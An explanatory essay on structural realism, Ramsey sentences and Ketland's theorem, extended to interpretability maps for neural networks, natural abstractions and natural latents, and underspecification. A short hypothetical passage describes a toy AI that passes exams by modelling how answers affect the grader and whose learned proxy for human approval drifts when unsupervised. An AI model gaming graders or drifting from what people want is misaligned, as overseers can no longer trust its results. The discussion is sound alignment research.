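Russell agreed at once, in a letter to Newman, that his claim was "either false or trivial", and said he was "somewhat ashamed" not to have noticed this himself. He said he had never really meant that we know only structure. He had assumed that some relations in space and time connect our perceptions with events we don't perceive, and that we know what those relations are because they also hold among perceptions. This is a sensible repair, but it gives up the claim that our knowledge is purely structural. Demopoulos and Friedman also complain that Russell never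 explained why his theory of knowledge allowed us to be acquainted with such relations.

### A small theory and its Ramsey sentence

Newman's example of four objects doesn't involve observation, but a scientific theory connects unobservable things with things we can see. In 1929 the philosopher Frank Ramsey described a way of rewriting theories that preserves this connection. The rewritten theory, called a *Ramsey sentence*, replaces each theoretical term with "there is something that plays this role".

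Consider a small theory of magnets. Some metal bars attract iron filings, written $A(x)$, and some deflect a compass needle, written $D(x)$. Nobody can see why. The theory explains both facts by aligned particles, with $C(x,y)$ for "bar $x$ contains $y$" and $P(y)$ for "$y$ is an aligned particle":

$$\forall x\,[A(x) \leftrightarrow \exists y\,(C(x,y) \wedge P(y))]$$

$$\forall x\,[D(x) \leftrightarrow \exists y\,(C(x,y) \wedge P(y))]$$

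A bar attracts filings if and only if it contains an aligned particle, and it deflects a needle under the same condition. So the bars that attract filings are exactly the ones that deflect a needle, and anyone can test this.

To form the Ramsey sentence, replace $C$ and $P$ with variables and claim only that some relation and some property fit:

$$\exists Y\,\exists Z\,\forall x\,\{[A(x) \leftrightarrow \exists y\,(Y(x,y) \wedge Z(y))] \wedge [D(x) \leftrightarrow \exists y\,(Y(x,y) \wedge Z(y))]\}$$

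This has the same testable consequence as the original theory. It still requires unobservable things, but it doesn't mention containment or alignment.

Suppose there are three bars. The first and third attract filings and deflect a needle, while the second does neither. Pick any unobservable thing, such as one electron in a distant star. Let $Y$ relate the first and third bars to that electron and relate nothing else, and let $Z$ be true of the electron alone. The right-hand side of each condition is then true for the first and third bars and false for the second, as required. So the Ramsey sentence is true even if none of the bars contains an aligned particle.

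The Ramsey sentence is false if some bar attracts filings without deflecting a needle, whatever $Y$ and $Z$ we choose, or if there are no unobservable things at all. Otherwise it is true. A more demanding theory might require each attracting bar to have its own particle, and its Ramsey sentence would then require at least two unobservable things. So whether the sentence is true depends on what we can observe and how many unobservable things there are, but not on what those things are like.

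### Ketland's theorem

Demopoulos and Friedman argued in 1985 that the same is true of every theory. They claimed that a theory's Ramsey sentence follows from mathematics alone if the theory is consistent, all its observable consequences are true, and the world contains the right number of things.

Ketland's *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification* shows that this is almost correct and proves an exact version. Ketland calls a model (a situation that the theory allows) *empirically correct* if its observable part has the same structure as the observable part of the real world. A model is *full* if every set of its objects counts as a property and every set of pairs counts as a relation, apart from some restrictions that keep observable and unobservable things separate. His theorem is that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a full model that is empirically correct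 and contains as many unobservable objects as the world does.

One direction of the proof is short. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations on the world's objects satisfy the theory. Those objects and relations form a model of the theory, which automatically has the right observable part and the right number of objects.

For the other direction, we start with a model that meets both conditions. We can pair its observable objects with the real ones so that their observable relations match. We can pair its unobservable objects with the real ones in any way at all, because there are equally many. For each theoretical relation in the model, we then define a new relation that holds between real objects exactly when the theoretical relation holds between their partners. These new relations satisfy the theory, so the Ramsey sentence is true. The magnet example used the electron in the distant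 star in this way.

Demopoulos and Friedman's version is slightly wrong because all of a theory's observable consequences can be true even when it has no empirically correct model. Ketland gives an example from arithmetic, where statements about whole numbers stand in for observations. The theory proves of each number that it lacks a certain property, but also proves that something has the property. Everything it implies in pure arithmetic is true, yet any model of it must contain objects other than the ordinary numbers. Ketland suspects that a scientific example would depend on whether there are infinitely many observable things, so the correction makes little difference to Newman's point.

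A simple theory of time shows how much the Ramsey sentence leaves out. Suppose the theory is that instants, ordered by "before", have the same structure as the real numbers ordered by "less than". If "instant" and "before" are theoretical terms, the Ramsey sentence requires only that some things in the world have this structure under some relation. If space is continuous, the points inside a teapot meet this requirement.

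Worrall and Elie Zahar had proposed that a theory's Ramsey sentence expresses its structural content, so the theorem also affects Fresnel's theory, which becomes the claim that *some* quantity obeys the equations and has a square that matches the measured brightness. Anyone can produce such a quantity by taking square roots of the measurements and choosing suitable signs. Fresnel's success was impressive because his formula gave the right brightness at every angle, and an opponent of realism can accept that too.

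Under the theorem, a structural realist can say little about empirically equivalent theories. If Lorentz's theory and Einstein's both have empirically correct models of the right size, both Ramsey sentences are true. In 1973 Jane English had already shown that empirically adequate Ramsey sentences can't contradict one another. The conflict over the ether disappears only because neither sentence describes the ether or spacetime in enough detail to contradict the other.

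Demopoulos and Friedman compare Newman's argument with the philosopher Hilary Putnam's later argument about what words refer to. Putnam took a consistent theory whose observable consequences are true and assigned its theoretical words to things in the world so that the whole theory was true. If only observation and structure determine what the words mean, nothing rules out his assignment. Physicists mean something more definite by "electron" than this allows, but a pure structuralist can't explain what that more definite meaning is.

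### Restricting the relations

Newman's construction works because any set of pairs counts as a relation. An obvious reply is to count only some sets as relations, such as those that are natural in the sense of Lewis's natural properties. The relation between the bars and the distant electron is presumably not natural, so it would no longer make the Ramsey sentence true.

Rudolf Carnap tried something like this in 1928. He wanted to define every scientific concept by its structure, but noticed that shuffling the objects gives different relations with the same structure. He therefore considered only *founded* relations, which correspond to something natural that a person can experience, and suggested treating "founded" as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman call this absurd, and it does seem wrong that logic alone could tell us which relations are natural.

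A structural realist doesn't have to follow Carnap in calling naturalness a matter of logic. But natural and unnatural relations can have the same structure, so whether a relation is natural depends on more than its structure. The restriction to natural relations therefore answers Newman's objection by adding a claim, though a very general one, about the nature of unobservable things.

Pierre Cruse, and Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi, looked instead at which words the Ramsey sentence replaces. Many ordinary words, such as "contains" and "larger than", apply to both observable and unobservable things. Ketland replaces words that connect the two with variables, though he describes the question as delicate. If we leave "contains" in place, the first half of the magnet theory becomes

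$$\exists Z\,\forall x\,[A(x) \leftrightarrow \exists y\,(C(x,y) \wedge Z(y))]$$

The electron in a distant star no longer qualifies, because it isn't inside any bar. The bars that attract filings must actually contain unobservable things.

This is only a limited improvement. Let $Z$ be the property of being inside the first or third bar. The sentence is then true as long as those two bars contain particles of any kind, aligned or not, that are not also in the second. Melia and Saatsi recognised that versions of Newman's argument return in this way. They thought the best defence was to include expressions such as "it is a law that", because the truth of sentences containing them depends on more than which objects have which properties. Being inside the first or third bar may go along with attracting filings, but no law of magnetism connects the two. Ketland's proof pairs off objects and copies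 relations, which need not preserve laws or causes.

This seems the best reply to Newman. It fits what scientists mean, since someone who explains magnetism by aligned particles is claiming that the alignment makes the bars attract filings. Newman could still ask how we understand laws and causes among things we never perceive. The obvious answer is that we learn what laws and causes are from observable cases and extend the ideas to unobservable ones, as we do with "contains". This answer is close to what Russell wrote in his letter, and it means we know something besides structure.

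### Accepting the result, or giving up objects

Ioannis Votsis argued in 2003 that Newman had not shown that structural claims are uninformative. He has a point, because although mathematics guarantees that enough objects can have the structure *W*, scientists needed experiments to arrive at *W* instead of some other structure. Drawing on Quine, Votsis also suggested that such knowledge may be the most we can hope for.

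Sebastian Lutz distinguishes two readings of Russell's view. On the first, we know only that *some* relation has the structure *W*, so we know little more than how many objects there are, as Newman claimed. On the second, we know the structure of the relations that actually hold, which would be substantial knowledge even if we didn't know what those relations are. With the four objects, the difference is between knowing that some relation puts them in a line and knowing that one particular, unnamed relation does.

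The second kind of knowledge seems to require some way of picking out the unnamed relation. We could describe it as the one that causes certain perceptions, but that description relies on causes again. Without some such description, someone who accepts Newman's result as harmless believes little more than a constructive empiricist does, who accepts that the theory is empirically adequate. According to Ketland, the Ramsey sentence adds to empirical adequacy only a condition on the number of unobservable things.

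Ladyman and Steven French instead adopted the ontic version, on which objects are nothing apart from the relations they stand in. If they are right, Newman cannot start with a set of objects and then impose relations on them. French and Ladyman were partly motivated by quantum mechanics, in which exchanging two electrons makes no physical difference, so it is unclear what makes each one a separate object. Ladyman also thinks structure includes what is possible and necessary, which is left out if a relation is treated as a set of pairs.

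Wallace defends a related position. He thinks structural realism is hard to state because of the habit of writing theories as sentences about objects and their properties. Physicists present a theory as a mathematical structure together with an account of how it represents physical systems, and Wallace would start from the structure itself.

Ketland objects to any view that identifies a theory with mathematical structures. Anyone who claims that a structure represents the physical world has to explain which physical relations it corresponds to. Otherwise the claim is just that *some* physical relations have that structure, and Newman's argument applies again. Wallace can answer that physicists do explain how their mathematics represents the world, for example by describing how to measure a quantity. That is a good answer, but the explanation then provides part of what a purely structural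 description was supposed to provide. The ontic version changes what a realist believes exists, but the realist still has to say which structures are physical.

### Matching a neural network to any algorithm

The same problem arises for people who want to know how a neural network produces its answers. A network works in layers, and the state of each layer is a list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can inspect these numbers directly, unlike Russell's outside world. But a list of several hundred numbers has no labels, so researchers have to decide which features of it correspond to the steps of an algorithm.

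In one task, a network sees two pairs of objects and must answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. To test whether a network uses it, researchers run the network on an input where the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the right answer is "no". They then replace the part of the activations that supposedly records the first comparison with the same part from another run, in which the first pair did not match. If they have found the right part and the network uses this algorithm, the answer should change to "yes".

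Networks often spread a variable over many activations. Researchers therefore use an invertible map, usually a linear one such as a rotation, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back. When a network gives the outputs that an algorithm predicts under all such swaps, they call the algorithm a *causal abstraction* of the network.

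Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map can be any invertible function on each layer. They prove that a network then matches every algorithm that solves the task, given five assumptions:

- There are only countably many possible inputs, as with text or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- From every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
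- The network has enough layers and neurons to assign the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
- The network itself solves the task.

The proof in effect builds a lookup table. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, one for a variable in the algorithm and one left over. The map gives each input its own number and writes it in both coordinates, so the first input becomes (0.1, 0.1) and the second becomes (0.2, 0.2). Since the first coordinate identifies the whole input, it determines whatever value the variable should have.

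Swapping the first coordinate from the second run into the first run gives (0.2, 0.1), which no input produces. The map can therefore send it back to any activations it hasn't already used, and the third assumption guarantees that some of them lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map never runs out of unused activations, because there are only countably many swaps of this kind and uncountably many activations to choose from.

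This closely resembles Ketland's theorem. A theory's Ramsey sentence is true if the theory has a model with the right observable part and the right number of objects. Similarly, a network matches an algorithm if it gives the right outputs, it is large enough, and some technical conditions hold. In both cases, one can construct the remaining structure to fit.

Sutter and colleagues also tested what happens when they know which algorithm a network uses. They trained small networks to take six items and answer whether the third matches the fourth and, in addition, either the first matches the second or the fifth matches the sixth. They compared two algorithms that always give the same answer. The first starts by checking two combinations of matches, each of which includes the match between the third and fourth items. The second checks that match separately. When they trained a network to use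 the first algorithm, a linear map in the second layer matched that algorithm almost perfectly, but matched the second only about 75 percent of the time. With a more flexible, nonlinear map, the difference almost vanished.

Their most striking test used untrained language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. The models could not do the task with random parameters, so the theorem did not apply to them. Yet nonlinear maps made models of every size match the algorithm perfectly, because the maps had learned to do the task themselves, using whatever information about the sentence remained in the random activations.

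When the test sentences used names that the map had not been trained on, the group could find no map that worked for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained version, a nonlinear map still matched perfectly and a linear one did reasonably well. A perfect score on familiar names was therefore poor evidence about how the untrained model worked.

Even without a lookup table, a map can find variables that a system doesn't seem to use. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit for the task with two pairs. It stores the final answer and whether the first pair matches, but it never separately computes whether the second pair matches. A map can still recover that by checking whether the two stored values agree, much as a speaker of "grue" and "bleen" can recover "green". Many people would deny that the circuit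 uses the algorithm with two comparisons, although a map turns one into the other.

Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of arguments by Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system carries out any computation, if computation is defined loosely enough. They are willing to accept the loose definition, because an experimenter can use even a complicated map to control the network's output. But they deny that every such map gives a good explanation. A good explanation should also help predict what the network will do with new inputs, and there is little reason to expect an arbitrary map to do so.

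Restricting the map therefore addresses the same problem for networks that restricting relations to natural or causal ones addresses in Newman's objection. If any set of pairs counts as a relation, some relation will have the required structure. Similarly, some map will reveal the required variables if any invertible function is allowed. With these restrictions, a claim to have found the structure or variables can be false. In the trained networks, a linear map matched one of the two algorithms much better than the other, which was informative only because the map could not simply be built to fit both.

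The limits need their own justification. A reasonable case for linear maps is that networks repeatedly multiply their activations by matrices, and a later layer can easily use a variable stored linearly. But some small networks store sequences nonlinearly, so a linear map can miss variables that a network uses. Sutter and colleagues found no general rule for deciding how much complexity to allow.

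Researchers who study networks can choose a map using some inputs and then test it on others, as the experiment with new names did. Russell had no such test, because nobody can inspect the unobservable world to check which relation has the structure *W*. But anyone who claims that two predictors share a structure still has to say which maps are allowed. If every map were allowed, any two networks that kept all the information in their inputs would match perfectly, so measures of similarity between models have to rule some maps out.

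## Whether one predictor's concepts can be translated into another's

A map from one network's activations to another's is a kind of translation. People who worry about powerful AI want to know whether there will be a short and reliable translation between an AI's concepts and ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects there won't be one, at least where it matters most. John Wentworth thinks there probably will be, because he believes the world itself favours certain concepts.

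### Alien concepts or shared ones

*AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. One is that an AI doesn't think in the concepts people use, and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". For example, he thought the contents of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would probably not translate into human thinking even if researchers could read them.

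In the same essay, Yudkowsky writes that there is something like a single answer to what the environment is really like, and that training pushes a system towards it because wrong predictions make the system perform worse. (He thinks nothing corrects its goals in the same way.) So he expects a powerful AI to predict correctly using concepts that are not ours, which is the possibility that the argument from precedent is meant to support.

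Wentworth's view is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. An abstraction here is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and discards the rest. Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three claims:

- For most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information that is relevant far away from it.
- People's everyday concepts are summaries of this kind.
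- Many kinds of learner find and use roughly the same summaries.

His standard example is a gas in a closed box. A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, and each needs six numbers to describe its position and velocity. But every collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' motion. Wentworth and David Lorell explain in *The Plan 2025 Update* that after a short time, only the gas's energy, its volume and the number of molecules help predict what it will do. This is equally true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because the chaos is a property of the gas.

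Yudkowsky also put his view more mildly in a 2024 comment, where he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expected larger differences in concepts about possible actions, and the largest in concepts that depend partly on how the thinker itself works. For example, an AI might have no notion of "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. Martin Randall, another commenter, pointed out that this is far from "utterly alien". This version of Yudkowsky's view is fairly close to Wentworth's on electrons and gases, but further from it on the concepts people would need to tell an AI what they want.

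### An AI that models the world in quantum fields

Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) asks what would follow if natural abstraction failed. In the discussion below the post, he describes a toy AI that models the whole world directly in quantum fields. Its simulation contains people, in the sense that some patterns in the fields behave as people do, but the AI never reasons with the concept of a person. It could pass an exam without understanding the questions as a human does, by simulating how each possible answer would physically affect the grader and giving the one that earns the mark.

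Suppose someone asks this AI to run a company in a way its owners would accept after long deliberation. A commenter objected that the AI could easily find out what "company" and "accept" mean by predicting how people would answer questions about them. Another replied that this works while there are real people whose answers it can predict. When nobody is available to judge its actions, the AI has to rely on an internal stand-in for human approval. That stand-in matched people's reactions during training, but it is a pattern in quantum fields and may cover quite different things in new situations.

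Wentworth thinks that in such a world most technical plans for AI safety would fail. An AI could not reliably follow instructions whose meaning it couldn't represent. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would keep whatever fitted its own concept of "humans". Researchers reading its internals would find only rough correlations with ideas they recognised. In that case, he would find a 99 percent chance of catastrophe reasonable. He thinks there is about a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this.

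The commenter David Jilk doubted that an AI could be both so alien and so dangerous. He argued that an AI unable to understand human concepts at all could not learn from human books, so it would have to rediscover electrons through its own experiments, which takes time. This is a good point about systems that learn by reading, but it doesn't apply to the toy AI, which starts with a complete physics and doesn't need books.

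### The natural latents theorem

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when translation is guaranteed. Two learners, Alice and Bob, agree on the probability of every possible pair of observations $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the observations with a hidden variable, or *latent*, $\Lambda_A$ for Alice and $\Lambda_B$ for Bob. These variables may be completely different. Alice wants to be sure that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers, whatever variable he has chosen.

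Two conditions matter. A variable satisfies *mediation* if the observations are independent of each other once its value is known:

$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid \lambda) = P(x_1 \mid \lambda)\,P(x_2 \mid \lambda)$$

It then accounts for everything that one observation reveals about the other. A variable satisfies *redundancy* if each observation alone is enough to determine it, so that there are functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ with

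$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The theorem assumes that both learners' variables satisfy mediation. Alice then has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, whether or not Bob's does.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose Alice's variable is natural, and fix any value of Bob's. Let $p$ be the probability, given that value, that Alice's variable equals $a$. Since Bob's variable satisfies mediation, $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent at this point, and the probability that both equal $a$ is $p^2$. But the two are always equal to each other, so that probability is also $p$. Hence

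$$p^2 = p$$

and $p$ is either 0 or 1. Bob's value leaves only one possibility for Alice's.

For the converse, Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable. This satisfies mediation trivially, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about it. Alice's variable must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could equally have used $X_2$, so her variable must be a function of $X_2$ as well, and these two conditions together are redundancy.

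### Two thousand flips of a coin

Suppose a bag contains three kinds of coin, which land heads 25, 50 and 75 percent of the time. Someone draws one coin and flips it 1,000 times to produce a batch of results $X_1$, then flips the same coin another 1,000 times to produce $X_2$.

Alice's hidden variable is the kind of coin. If she doesn't know it, the first batch helps her a lot in predicting the second, because 750 heads in one makes about 750 likely in the other. Once she knows it, the first batch doesn't help any further, so mediation holds. Redundancy holds almost perfectly, because either batch is enough to identify the coin. A fair coin gives 500 heads on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, and the chance of getting below 375 or above 625 is less than one in a trillion.

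Bob's hidden variable is the number of heads in the first batch, and he has a formula that turns it into probabilities for the second. He has never thought about kinds of coin, but he makes the same forecasts as Alice. His variable also satisfies mediation, since the order of the heads adds no information about the coin. If Bob's variable has the value 512, Alice can tell that the coin is fair, so translation works in the direction the theorem covers. Bob cannot recover 512 from the word "fair", which fits 490 or 505 just as well.

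If Alice had used the number of heads in the *second* batch, she would have had no guarantee. From Bob's 512, she could expect her number to be around 500, but she could not work out whether it was 488 or 517. Both learners would still predict equally well.

Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case, in which the coin's bias can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. They ask whether each batch has more heads than tails. The two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the bias is close to one half, and on average knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. The approximate version of the theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most twice that much uncertainty about the majority, or about 0.12 bits.

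The exact bias is harder to handle, because 1,000 flips of a nearly fair coin determine it only to within a couple of percentage points. Rounding doesn't entirely help, since coins with the same rounded bias still differ a little, which leaves the two batches slightly dependent. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier used a looser, probabilistic version of their conditions, which gives a less satisfactory guarantee. They then believed they had proved that whenever a looser latent exists, a strict one does too. According to a correction in the forum version of *Natural Latents*, the proof had a fatal flaw and the problem is still open. Temperature raises the same difficulty as the bias, so the open problem affects their favourite example.

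### The theorem and the ether

Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss the ether, but it makes a good test, and what follows is an application of their theorem and not a result of theirs. Suppose two laboratories each measure the colour of the same lamp, and let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be their records. Einstein's hidden variable is $s$, the lamp's wavelength as laboratory instruments show it. Lorentz's is the pair $(v, s)$, where $v$ is the laboratories' velocity through the ether. In his finished theory $v$ makes no difference to any record:

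$$P(x_1, x_2 \mid v, s) = P(x_1, x_2 \mid s)$$

If each record is accurate enough to give $s$, and any remaining errors are independent, then $s$ is a natural latent. The theorem implies that $s$ can be recovered from Lorentz's pair, which is obvious here because it only requires ignoring $v$.

The velocity fails redundancy completely, because the records give no information about it. If Lorentz begins with 1,024 equally likely values for $v$, he has 10 bits of uncertainty, and he still has 10 bits after reading a thousand records. No function of the records can equal $v$ unless he knew it from the start. He also believes that the lamp's light has a true wavelength in the ether, which depends on both $s$ and $v$ and differs from the measured one by about one part in 10,000 if the earth moves at 30 kilometres a second. Einstein has nothing from which to calculate this ether wavelength.

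The theorem covers only hidden variables that the data reveal several times over, so the ether is not a counterexample. But it does show how much the theorem leaves out. Like the eclipse program that stored a drift, a predictor may carry variables that nobody could reconstruct from its forecasts. This hardly matters for prediction, but it would matter if the predictor also had a goal that concerned $v$.

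The theorem guarantees that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists, but not that the function is short or that anyone could find it. The guarantee holds for the quantum-field AI, because a complete description of the fields in a box of gas determines the temperature. Yet Wentworth offers this AI as a picture of what *failed* translation might look like. In his 2024 post, he worries about translations too long to fit inside the system. The same question of how much complexity to allow came up for maps between networks and algorithms, and the theorem doesn't answer it either.

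### Must natural latents exist, and would a learner use them?

Wentworth and Lorell say that many sets of observations have no natural latent. For example, it might rain in both of two towns on 40 percent of days, in neither on 40 percent, and in each one alone on 10 percent. Because all four combinations occur, a variable that can be worked out from either town's weather alone must have the same value every day, so it cannot explain why the towns tend to be wet together. Alice could use rain in the first town as her hidden variable and Bob could use rain in the second. They would agree on all the probabilities, but their variables would match on only 80 percent of days.

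Even where natural latents exist, a learner may have no use for them. In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Alfred Harwood argues that systems that share abstractions do so almost entirely because they are alike. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Honeybees recognise the dance that signals where nectar is, but humans took years of study to learn what it means.

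One of Harwood's examples is a game on a board of 36 black or white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and flips colours. In one version, the player scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store what to do for each of the 72 combinations of pixel and colour. A program that has to be short will use the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", which reduce the 72 cases to four. If an identical learner scores for a white rim and a black centre, it will form the concepts "rim" and "centre" instead. Harwood concludes that the hypothesis needs so many conditions about similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals that it comes close to the claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

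A defender of the hypothesis replied that only the shared environment is essential. If capable, general-purpose systems with different senses or goals failed to converge, he would count that as evidence against the hypothesis. Humans can't see radio waves or ultraviolet light, but they found both concepts useful once they had instruments to detect them. Weaker systems may use only some of the natural abstractions, as bees do. Another commenter said that "top half" was a feature only of the scoring, not of the pixel world. If both players shared one board, each would have to predict the other and would have a reason to learn all four concepts.

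Defenders also concede that a system can predict correctly without natural abstractions, but say that this takes vast computing resources. The quantum-field AI is an example. An exact description of $n$ interacting two-state particles generally takes $2^n$ numbers. For 300 particles that is about $2 \times 10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no physical computer will model a tree this way, let alone a company.

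This is a convincing reason to expect every real predictor to use summaries of some kind, but a less convincing reason to expect the *same* summaries, because the resources a summary requires depend on what a system has to predict and what it can already compute. Harwood allows that there might be an objectively best set of abstractions, but says that someone would then have to prove separately that successful systems must use it. The theorem does not prove this. Wentworth and Lorell suggest only that a predictor with limited bandwidth will *often* represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation. In *The Plan 2025 Update* they call natural latents a foothold, with more work still to do. A commenter there repeats a version of Yudkowsky's worry that "love" and "humor" may be natural only for minds built like ours. The theorem does not count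 against this worry, since it applies only to what shows up in the shared observations.

### How far the physics cases reach

Lorentz and Einstein disagreed about the ether, but both knew what a mirror, a clock and a dark fringe were. Heisenberg and Schrödinger could point to the same spectral line, and a Bohmian and an Everettian see the same flash on the same screen. All of them had human eyes, grew up among similar objects, and learned much of the same physics before they disagreed. Their rival concepts were about things nobody could observe. These cases show that theoretical concepts can vary while everyday ones stay fixed, but they are not evidence for or against the possibility that a successful predictor could lack the concept of a mirror or a tree.

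The theorem also assumes this common ground, since Alice and Bob must already agree on what $X_1$ and $X_2$ are. So does *condensation*, a newer theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat. *Condensation and Relevance* describes the theory as starting from agreement on a few observable things, such as instrument readings, and trying to derive agreement on abstract concepts. The theory handles many hidden variables at once, each attached to its own group of observations, and *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents* shows that the agreement of two natural latents is a special case of condensation's main result. Physicists can safely start from agreement on observations, but with a machine that receives pixels or text, part of what we want to find out is whether it divides its input into the pieces we would choose.

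*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that whether concepts can be translated will depend on the kind of concept. Since the ancient Greeks, people have replaced their ideas about fundamental physics several times but have kept roughly the same idea of a dog. Once a system can pick out dogs reliably, making it more advanced may not make its concept of a dog any stranger, because there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people use. The essay says alien concepts are very likely in theoretical physics. The physics cases fit this division quite well. But the claim about dogs covers only systems that can already pick them out, and does not imply that every learner will do so. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that the pressure an environment puts on a learner's concepts depends on the scale at which the learner observes it, and a learner that dealt only with single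 molecules would have little use for the concept of a dog.

There is more reason to expect other predictors to share our concept of an individual tree than our general concept of trees. Any leaf of an oak contains nearly all of that oak's genome, so the genome can be learned from many separate parts, as redundancy requires. The leaves also share an age and a water supply, and a variable that made them independent once it was known would have to include those too. This is some reason to expect anything that studies oaks closely to find a variable for the individual tree. The general concept has weaker support because trees are not a single branch of the evolutionary tree of plants. A predictor that dealt mainly with genetics would group apple trees with strawberries, which belong to the same family, while one that dealt with shade or timber would group them with pines.

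## Networks that match on test data and diverge elsewhere

Training examples can leave open how two learners with the same task will group things. Suppose an engineer trains a neural network to sort 1,000 images into two piles, with only red squares in pile A and only blue circles in pile B. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape both get all 1,000 right. The two rules would do equally well on any further red squares and blue circles, but they would disagree on a red circle.

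### What decides the red circle

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how this can go. It receives one number for colour ($c = 1$ for red, $-1$ for blue) and one for shape ($s = 1$ for square, $-1$ for circle). Its output is

$$w_c\,c + w_s\,s$$

and training adjusts the weights $w_c$ and $w_s$ until the output is 1 for pile A and −1 for pile B. In every training image $c$ equals $s$, so the fit is perfect whenever $w_c + w_s = 1$. Sorting by colour alone means weights of 1 and 0, and sorting by shape alone means 0 and 1. Infinitely many mixtures fit just as well.

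Engineers usually train networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Because $c$ and $s$ are always equal here, each nudge changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. Networks normally start with small random weights. If $w_c$ starts at 0.1 and $w_s$ at −0.1, they finish at 0.6 and 0.4, and the network fits all 1,000 images exactly. Its output for a red circle is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it groups the circle with the red squares. If the starting values are swapped, the network also fits all the images exactly, but its output for a red circle is −0.2, so it groups the circle with the blue circles.

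A larger network can learn rules less tidy than these. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, discuss a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard set of images with random ones. Networks still learned to give nearly every training image its assigned label. The images labelled "frog" now had nothing in common except that label, so a network that picked them out had learned a *gerrymandered* predicate, one that lumps together unlike things, and it was even more gerrymandered than "grue". The network does badly on new images because random labels follow no pattern. But the same kind of network does well on new images when it is trained on the real labels, so its success can't be due to an inability to represent gerrymandered predicates.

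### Fifty networks with different random seeds

Engineers normally check a network on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many predictors that do equally well on such data. For the paper, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They changed only the *random seed*, the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights.

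On held-out photographs the copies got 75.9 percent right on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 percentage points. The researchers then gave them *stress tests*, which differ from the training data in some chosen way. On pixelated photographs the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, so copies two standard deviations below and above the average would get about 15 and 24.5 percent right. Someone who had seen only their nearly equal scores on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to expect such a difference. The study found similar problems with retinal photographs from a different camera, and with an early language model's use of gender stereotypes as shortcuts.

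The simplest case in the study was a textbook model of an epidemic, which has no network in it. If $I$ people are infected and $S$ out of a population of $N$ are still susceptible, then

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta I\,\frac{S}{N} - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which an infected person infects others and $D$ is the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and the case counts reveal little besides this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 5$ gives growth of 0.3 per day, and so does $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 20$. Both fit the first weeks equally well. But at the peak, about 23 percent of the population is infected at once on the first pair of values and about 58 percent on the second.

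Some later results are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs of language models and found that, for models of a given size, accuracy on common benchmarks was generally consistent across seeds, with two exceptions. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested whether language models give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical partner, and three seeds mostly agreed. They disagreed more on a few constructions, which tended to be ones the models handled poorly, with accuracy of around 75 percent (guessing would give 50). But neither paper used stress tests like the pixelated photographs, and the copies in the 2020 study also agreed on ordinary tests. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to work out how much more evidence researchers need to claim that one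 model beats another when they allow for variation between seeds.

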